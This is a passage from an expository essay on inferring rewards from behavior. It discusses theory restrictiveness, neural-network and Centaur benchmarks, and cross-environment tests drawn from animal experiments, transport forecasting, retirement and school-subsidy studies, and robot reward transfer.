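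*Could It Have Fit Anything?* also shows that researchers should examine each adjustable part separately. Fixing δ at 1 raised prospect theory's restrictiveness from 0.123 to 0.584 and barely reduced its completeness. The full theory's restrictiveness was 0.28 in the earlier study, but the two studies' scores aren't comparable because they generated random data differently.

A researcher can also commit to a parameter's likely values in advance instead of removing it. Einsiedler drew parameters from the range found in earlier research and used them to predict certainty equivalents without fitting. Expected utility theory, which weights probabilities at face value, kept 85 percent of the completeness it has when fitted, prospect theory kept 66 percent, and disappointment aversion kept 3 percent. The theories' formulas alone ruled out little conceivable behavior, but the parameter values from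 earlier research ruled out most of what the formulas allowed.

A psychologist could treat the moving cost the same way. If other experiments had put the cost between 0.3 and 0.5 for animals of this kind, the model with a cost would no longer fit every pair of percentages. It would predict that an animal's odds of choosing B are 1.8 to 2.7 times as high when it is at B as when it is at A. The observed ratio of 2.25 is within that range, and a ratio outside it would have counted against the model.

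### Neural networks as yardsticks

When nearly every situation in the data is new, a lookup table is useless, but researchers can still estimate how predictable behavior is by training a flexible neural network. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues did this with people's choices between pairs of gambles. Their data set had 9,831 pairs, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier one.

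Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to search whole classes of theories. In the simplest class, a person values a gamble by multiplying each payoff's utility by its probability and adding the results. The network learned the best utility function from the data instead of using one a theorist had proposed. Another class also let the network learn how people weight probabilities. The most general class let the choice depend in any way on everything about both gambles.

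They trained the networks on about 9,000 pairs and tested them on the rest. Accuracy here is the share of pairs for which a model predicted which gamble most people would choose:

| What the theory allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any utility function | 81.41% |
| Any utility function and any weighting of probabilities | 82.33% |
| A mixture of two utility functions and two weightings | 84.15% |
| Anything | 84.81% |

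The unrestricted network's advantage shows that the first two classes had missed a pattern. Those classes assume that a payoff's value doesn't depend on the other gamble. The mixture drops this assumption by selecting its functions according to the features of both gambles. It nearly matched the unrestricted network, and a person can still inspect its parts. One of its utility functions, for example, gives extra weight to losses.

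This is a problem for explanations of these choices that assign each payoff a fixed reward. Including the other gamble in the state could save the idea, but would make the reward much more flexible. Inattention may also explain some of the pattern. People in this online experiment avoided clearly worse gambles less reliably than people in laboratory studies do, as they would if some were guessing. A model used as a benchmark can fit such peculiarities of a data set along with the psychology.

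A network is also a poor benchmark when data are scarce. With as few gambles as earlier studies had used, theories devised by people tended to predict better than the networks, which pulled ahead only with more data. If a reward model outperforms a large network on a few hundred choices by a mouse, the network may just have had too little data to learn from.

Much smaller networks can help with this. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used networks that summarize all past events in very few numbers, often between one and four, in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. After each choice, the network updates these numbers according to what the animal did and whether it got a reward, then predicts the next choice. The rewards here are outcomes the experimenter delivered, and using the network doesn't require assuming that the animal is trying to maximize anything.

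A standard learning model also tracks a few numbers, but researchers specify how those numbers change, for example with a constant learning rate, whereas a tiny network learns the rule from the data. Across six tasks and eight data sets from animals and people, these networks predicted individuals' choices better than the standard models did. For people who had made only a few hundred choices, Ji-An and colleagues drew on data from many participants to train each person's network.

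Because the networks are small, researchers can plot how each outcome changes the internal numbers. The plots showed, among other things, that learning rates vary with the learner's current state. Fitting only models with a constant learning rate could not have revealed this. The tiny networks have more free parameters than the standard models, so their better predictions don't make them more restrictive theories. They do show which regularities a more restrictive theory still has to explain.

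### The dispute over Centaur

The most ambitious benchmark so far is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They argue that most theories in cognitive science cover only one kind of task. Prospect theory, for instance, doesn't explain how people learn or plan. To build a general model, they wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and trained an existing language model to predict the choices.

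Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.56 for models designed for each task. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64 percent, while the task-specific models gave it 57 percent. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

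Critics deny that this makes Centaur a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur contains no proposed mechanisms of cognition and is a step toward a unified model of behavior "*sans* cognition." The paper adds that Centaur could probably model any data that has some statistical regularity, including data that people didn't produce.

The charge of unlimited flexibility applies to Centaur's training but not to the finished model. If trained on the choices of imaginary people who always prefer the worse option, the same language model would probably learn to predict them. The training procedure would then have low restrictiveness, in Fudenberg, Gao and You's terms. Once trained, however, Centaur makes definite predictions about new participants that could have been wrong. Its success is good evidence that people's choices contain regularities the specialized models miss,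 but much weaker evidence about what produces those regularities.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task that psychologists use to study planning. A participant chooses one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other, and the planets have varying chances of treasure. Suppose the left ship takes someone to the right ship's planet, and they find treasure there. A person who repeats what worked will choose the left ship again, while a person who plans will switch to the right ship because it usually goes to that planet.

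People range from one extreme to the other, and Centaur's choices show a similar range when it performs the task on its own. The LAPITHS paper accepts this resemblance but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where the first choice leads. The same behavior could come from planning or from having learned what people's records usually look like.

Centaur's defenders could answer that inferred rewards have no mechanism either, and that a reward can explain why a mouse acts as it does without describing its brain. But a reward hypothesis at least specifies what the choices depend on, whereas nobody can read from Centaur's billions of parameters what people want, what they believe or how they choose. Centaur predicts better than the specialized models but explains less, which is acceptable if it is used as a benchmark.

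Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way to improve a simple rule for how people choose between two products that several experts have rated. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule got wrong. These are more useful than the rule's other mistakes, many of which occur on choices that are unpredictable. After they revised the rule to account for these choices, it predicted about as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand. A researcher who had inferred rewards for the labyrinth mice could likewise look for turns that a flexible network predicts and the rewards don't, then check whether a missing goal or a turning habit explains them.

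## Experiments that change the environment

To distinguish between the food reward, the logarithm of the old policy and a bare habit, the psychologist has to put the mouse in an environment where the three predict different behavior. In a cross-environment test, the researcher fits a reward in one environment, changes the environment, and uses a planner to predict the new behavior from the same reward. A bare habit can only predict that the old percentages will continue.

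### One door and four predictions

The animal in the two-chamber box leaves A 80 percent of the time and stays in B 90 percent of the time. Suppose the psychologist installs a door that jams half the time when the animal tries to leave A, but never when it tries to leave B.

One reward that fits the original behavior gives the animal 1.70 for each step it begins in B and takes away 0.41 for each attempt to move. Let D be the advantage of being in B, V(B) − V(A). In the original box, moving from A gained the animal 0.9D and cost it 0.41. With the faulty door, an attempt brings only half that gain, so the log odds are now:

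moving from A: 0.45D − 0.41

staying in B: 0.9D + 0.41

D also changes, because B is worth more when it is harder to get back to. Subtracting the soft Bellman equation for A from the one for B gives

0.1D = 1.70 + log(1 + exp(−0.41 − 0.9D)) − log(1 + exp(0.45D − 0.41))

The only solution is about 3.37, up from 1.99 in the original box. The log odds are then 1.11 and 3.44, so the animal should try to leave A 75 percent of the time and stay in B 97 percent of the time. It tries the door slightly less often because half its attempts fail, and it leaves B much less often because returning is now harder.

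The same calculation works for the other rewards that fit the original behavior perfectly:

| Reward | Tries to leave A | Stays in B |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the policy | 80% | 90% |
| Likes B, dislikes moving | 75% | 97% |
| Moving earns nothing | 77% | 95% |
| Staying earns nothing | Over 99% | 4% |

The last row follows from the reward, although it looks absurd. This animal gets a reward of 14.92 for each attempt to leave A, whether or not the door opens. A faulty door lets it collect that reward several times per visit, so it hurries back to A whenever it ends up in B.

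The psychologist can also use the table to plan the experiment. If the animal does like B and dislike moving, 100 choices in B would typically favor that reward over the logarithm of the policy by about 34 to 1, while 100 choices in A would favor it by only about 2 to 1. Distinguishing the second row from the third at odds of 20 to 1 would take about 500 choices in B, so a different change to the box might be better. Locking the exit from B would be useless, since the predicted effect is the same under all the rewards that fit.

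Researchers can also fit a reward to behavior in two environments and use it to predict behavior in a third. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which this works even if the data don't identify the reward.

### Rats that no longer want the food

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food, or out of a habit that no longer depends on the food. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind for free. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats ill after eating the earned kind and others ill after eating the free kind, until the rats refused that kind. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no pellets. Rats averse to the earned pellets pressed less than those averse to the free ones.

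All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference between the groups. No pellets came during the test, so the rats couldn't learn by trial and error that pressing now produced something nasty. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

This procedure, called *outcome devaluation*, changes how much the rat values the food but not what the lever does. Swapping the mouse's tunnels did the reverse, but the logic is the same. If a rat presses because it wants the food, its behavior should change when it stops wanting the food. If the reward is attached to the press itself, its behavior should stay the same.

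In 1982 Adams reported that the result depends on training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat. Psychologists call the first behavior *goal-directed* and the second *habitual*. Before the illness, a reward of 1 per pellet would have seemed a reasonable account of both groups, and no amount of testing on held-out data would have revealed the difference.

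Researchers have found the second result harder to produce in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people with extra training kept responding for a snack after eating their fill of it. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to create such habits.

### Forecasting a railway before it opened

Economists have run larger tests of this kind, sometimes with a rival model that assumes no reward. In the early 1970s, Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. Planners relied on gravity models, which predict traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine (2002) that these models had trouble predicting the effect of a new kind of transport.

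McFadden instead modeled each commuter's choice as a softmax over the available ways to travel. The value of each option depended on features such as waiting time and the distance to a stop. He could use the trips people already made to estimate how much they disliked these features, then calculate the value of a train they had never taken. Restricting value to a function of features made this forecast possible. The logarithm of the old policy can't be used to value a train, because nobody had yet had the chance to choose one.

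His team surveyed commuters before BART opened and interviewed them again in 1975:

| Way of getting to work | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% |

The official forecast for BART was about 15 percent, but Access Magazine attributes the figure partly to boosterism, so it isn't a fair measure of how well a reward-free model could predict.

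The BART forecast is less impressive when we look at the other rows. McFadden admits that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons." They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus, and errors like these can cancel out in a forecast of one total.

The softmax itself may have contributed to the errors in McFadden's forecast. It assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of travelers from every existing one. Suppose 70 percent of commuters drive and 30 percent take the bus, and a new train is exactly as good as the bus. The softmax predicts that 54 percent will drive and 23 percent will use each form of public transport. But if people regard the train as another kind of bus, it should take its passengers mostly from the bus. McFadden predicted too few people in cars and too many on buses. This flaw would produce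 errors in those directions, though his own explanation concerns walking.

Later forecasters did not repeat his success. According to a comment in Access Magazine, few forecasts for rail systems in other cities came close to the actual numbers, even though McFadden's models were available to anyone. The comment doesn't give the number of forecasters who used the models, so the poor record may be due more to the forecasters than to the method.

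### A bonus for retiring

Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, compared reward models with reward-free ones. They studied 993 male office workers aged 50 or over at a large American firm. In 1982 the firm unexpectedly offered many older workers a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired that year. Retirement rates among those eligible roughly doubled. Lumsdaine and colleagues fitted their models to retirements in 1980 and used them to predict what the 800 men still at the firm would do in 1982.

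In two of the models, workers weigh income from work against income in retirement, now and in future years. The *dynamic programming* model solves a Bellman equation. The simpler *option value* model compares retiring now with retiring at the single future date that looks best today, so it ignores the benefit of being able to change plans later. The third model, a *probit*, predicts the chance of retiring from a weighted sum of facts about the worker, such as next year's pay and the growth of his pension, without assuming that he is maximizing anything.

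The scores below measure the gap between predicted and actual retirements at each age, so lower is better:

| Model | Fit to 1980 | Prediction of 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Probit with pay, pension and Social Security | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Probit with age | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, version with softmax choice | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, version with bell-shaped noise | 40.7 | 25.0 |

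Of the five models, the one that fitted 1980 best was one of the worst at predicting 1982. It greatly overestimated the effect of the bonus because it took only the next year into account. The probit with age predicted almost no response to the bonus, although it described 1980 well by capturing the ages at which people retire.

The reward models still made large errors at particular ages. The option value model was nearly exact at 60, where it predicted that 42.4 percent would retire and 42.5 percent did, up from 11.3 percent the year before. But at 58 it predicted 29.9 percent and only 17.5 percent retired, and at 65 it predicted 45.4 percent and 89.5 percent retired. Many men seem to have retired at 65 because it was the customary age, whatever the financial incentives, and a reward based on income doesn't account for that custom.

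We also learn less about the men's preferences from this success than we might expect. The two versions of the dynamic programming model both predicted the response to the bonus well, but their estimates of what the men wanted were very different. The softmax version estimated a yearly discount factor of 0.62 and put the value of a dollar in retirement at 1.9 times that of a dollar earned by working. The other version's estimates were 0.92 and 3.0.

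The two versions' predictions differ for other changes. Lumsdaine and colleagues simulated raising the earliest age for Social Security benefits from 62 to 65. The softmax version predicts that the retirement rate at age 62 would fall by about a third, from 26.9 to 17.7 percent. The other version predicts a fall of about 15 percent, from 24.1 to 20.5. A reward that passes one cross-environment test may therefore fail the next, and the most useful second test would be one for which the rewards that passed the first make different predictions.

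In the test, the option value rule did nearly as well as the more sophisticated dynamic programming model, although the rule is not fully optimal. In *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement* (1992), the same three economists extended the comparison to women and again found that both reward models predicted the response to the bonus rather well.

### A school subsidy predicted from families who didn't get it

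Researchers can't always be sure that nothing else changed from one year to the next. A randomized experiment removes this problem. In 1997 Mexico began a program called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about $55 a month, around a quarter of a family's income. To evaluate the program, the government randomly assigned 506 villages to receive it or serve as a comparison.

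Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model of parents' decisions using only families that weren't receiving the subsidy. The parents in the model decide when to have children and whether each child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. They value consumption, their own leisure, and their children's schooling. After fitting these preferences, Todd and Wolpin added the subsidy to the model and predicted how attendance would change. Their predictions were close to the actual difference in attendance between the two groups of villages. They published the work in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

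None of the families in the data had ever received money for attending school, so Todd and Wolpin used children's wages to infer the effect of a subsidy. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned, and this amount varied between families. Suppose two parents earn 200 pesos a week and their child could earn 50. A subsidy of 20 would give them a choice between 220 pesos with the child in school and 250 with the child at work. Parents who earn 220 and whose child could earn 30 face the same choice without a subsidy.

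This assumes that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso from their child's work. In a rival study, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago allowed the two to have different effects, but this required data from families already in the program. Todd and Wolpin also had to assume that the comparison families didn't expect to join the program later. If those families had expected to join, the model should have fitted their behavior worse in 1998 than in 1997, before the program began. It fitted both years about equally well.

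Todd and Wolpin add that researchers often choose a model because it fits the data they have, but they did not use data from the families in the program to choose theirs. They then used the model to predict the effects of untried policies and found a schedule of payments that would increase schooling more than the program's at a similar cost. The experiment tested only the program's schedule, so this recommendation still depends on the model.

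Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used the same approach with a much more flexible reward. They studied people who read fiction in installments and pay for some of the chapters, and used neural networks to infer a reward that depends on each chapter's text. Because a reader can always stop, they fixed the reward for stopping at zero as an anchor. According to Rawat and Rust, the model was estimated from the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group changed its behavior. This is encouraging for inverse reinforcement learning in particular, because nobody could have written a simple formula for what makes a chapter worth reading.

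### Rewards that survive a change of body

Engineers can run a cleaner test because they can give a simulated agent a known reward. In 2018 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine recorded a simulated four-legged robot called the ant that had learned to run. They inferred a reward from its movements, then disabled two of its legs. A new agent trained in the damaged body with the inferred reward learned to crawl. The policy from GAIL, a method that imitates an expert's behavior, failed completely.

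GAIL trains a program to distinguish the expert's behavior from the imitator's and rewards the imitator for fooling it. That reward depends on how often the expert visits each state, which in turn depends on the expert's body. Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, divides what the program learns into two parts:

g(s,a) + βh(s′) − h(s)

The second part has the form of a shaping bonus, so it can absorb whatever in the learned reward is specific to the old body. The researcher discards this part and keeps g. But Rawat and Rust explain that the separation is guaranteed only if actions have deterministic effects and both the true reward and g depend on the state alone. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a version in which g also depended on the action failed to transfer.

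The comparison was slightly uneven, because the agent with the inferred reward could practice in the damaged body and the imitating policy could not. But the point of having a reward is that an agent can use it to judge new ways of moving, which it can't do with a record of the old movements. The test is still easy by the standards of psychology, since the expert really had been trained to maximize a reward.

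### Deciding what to blame for a failure

Suppose the psychologist installs the faulty door and the animal still moves from A 80 percent of the time and stays in B 90 percent, as the logarithm of the policy predicts. An animal that likes B and dislikes moving would do the same if it hadn't noticed the fault, because it would still be planning for the old box. If it had noticed some of the failures and believed that the door opened 75 percent of the time, it would move from A 78 percent of the time and stay in B 93 percent. The psychologist could mistake this for evidence for the hypothesis that moving earns nothing, which predicted 77 and 95 percent.

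Giving the animal more time in the new box would correct its beliefs, but it also lets the animal learn by trial and error. This doesn't matter if the psychologist claims only that the animal's behavior depends on B, because slow relearning supports that claim as well as immediate planning does. But if the claim is that the animal works out the consequences in advance, only its first choices after it learns about the door are relevant, which is why Adams and Dickinson withheld the pellets during their test. With human participants, experimenters can describe the change and ask questions to check that the participants understood it.

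Even well-informed people may draw the wrong conclusions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Mu and colleagues traced people's poor decisions in laboratory experiments to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule. Preferences inferred by assuming that those beliefs were correct would probably not have predicted the same people's choices in a task where their beliefs were accurate.

The planner can also change from one task to another. In 2022 Maria Eckstein and colleagues asked 291 people aged 8 to 30 to complete three learning tasks in one session, and fitted a standard learning model to each task to test whether a person's parameters in one predicted their parameters in another. The amount of noise in people's choices carried over to some extent, and it changed with age in similar ways across tasks. But the agreement was weaker than in simulations of people whose parameters were identical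 in every task. They found no evidence that learning rates carried over, and in some cases learning rates rose with age in one task and fell in another.

These parameters describe how people learn and choose, not what they want. The study therefore shows that a researcher can't assume the rest of the model stays fixed when the environment changes, but not that rewards fail to transfer. If the psychologist's animal chooses more carefully in the new box, its choice percentages will change even if its reward and beliefs are as assumed. Measuring the noise again in the new environment would help, but the more parameters the researcher refits there, the less the model predicts in advance.

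### Rewards that depend on the context

A more serious objection is that there may be no fixed reward to carry over. In 2018 Sophie Bavard and colleagues had people learn which symbol paid more in each of several pairs. The prize was 1 euro in some pairs and 10 cents in others. One symbol paid 10 cents 75 percent of the time and was the better choice in its pair. Another paid 1 euro 25 percent of the time and was the worse choice in its pair. When these two symbols were later offered together, people tended to choose the first, although it was worth 7.5 cents on average and the second was worth 25.

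A reward proportional to the money would have explained people's choices within the original pairs reasonably well but failed in the new pairing. People seem to have learned how good each symbol was compared with its partner. As with choices between gambles, a defender of inferred rewards can include the alternative in the state. But the researcher could then give every new environment its own reward, and no change of environment could count against the hypothesis. The repair is better if it comes with a rule, such as dividing each prize by the largest one available in its pair, because the rule predicts what people will do with prizes they haven't seen yet.

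The labyrinth mice are a simpler example of the problem. Their inferred reward maps had a peak at the location of the water port. If an experimenter moved the port to another dead end, the maps, taken literally, would predict that thirsty mice keep heading for the old location after they have found the new one, which nobody would expect. Researchers interpret the peak as a desire for water, but the fitted reward contains only locations, so this interpretation is an extra hypothesis. They would have to state it before moving the port. Otherwise, they could redraw the map to fit whatever the mice did.

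### Reward-free models that transfer

Critics can also reply that successfully predicting behavior in a new environment doesn't show that the agent is pursuing a reward if a model without rewards can predict it too. In Todd and Wolpin's example, a researcher could predict the effect of the subsidy by finding families without it who already face the same choice and seeing how many of their children attend school. Todd and Wolpin used this kind of matching in a 2008 paper, and it requires no formula for what parents value. But it still assumes that parents' decisions depend on how much money each option leaves them, which is also part of the reward model.

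Keane and Wolpin published a reward model of young men's careers in 1997. Todd and Wolpin report that it predicted later white-collar employment better than a reward-free model did, but blue-collar employment worse.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) made the comparison on a larger scale. It used certainty equivalents for various lotteries, collected from 44 groups of people, to compare expected utility theory and prospect theory with two machine learning methods that have no economic content. One of these, the random forest, averages many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries by a series of yes-or-no questions.

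When they trained and tested the models on the same group, the machine learning methods were slightly more accurate in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's. They then trained each model on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error any model achieved when fitted to the second group. In the best cases the two approaches did equally well. But at the 95th percentile of this ratio, where predictions were bad, it was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest.

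In an example from the paper, people say that an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth $3 to them. Expected utility theory can fit this answer with one parameter, and so can a decision tree that answers $3 to everything. For a new lottery that pays $20 with a 10 percent chance and $10 otherwise, the tree still predicts $3, while expected utility theory predicts about $10.80, close to the $11 that people in the example give.

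Andrews and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that learning the quirks of one group is why flexible methods transfer badly. First, prospect theory is also flexible, as its low restrictiveness showed. Second, the machine learning methods transferred about as well as the economic theories when the data came only from a study of 30 countries in which nearly everyone had valued the same 27 lotteries. The theories had an advantage when the lotteries changed, but not when only the people did. Testing an inferred reward on new animals in the same maze is therefore a much weaker test than testing it in a changed maze.

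The advantage also shrank when Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups instead of one. A reward-free method trained on more kinds of lotteries extrapolates less.

The same is true of the two-chamber box. A psychologist who had watched the animal with doors that jammed 25 percent and 75 percent of the time could draw a smooth curve through the results and make a good guess about a door that jammed half the time. The reward model requires only data from the original box and an assumption about which of the equivalent rewards is right. It can also predict what the animal would do if the psychologist made the exit from B unreliable instead, which the curve for the other door cannot.
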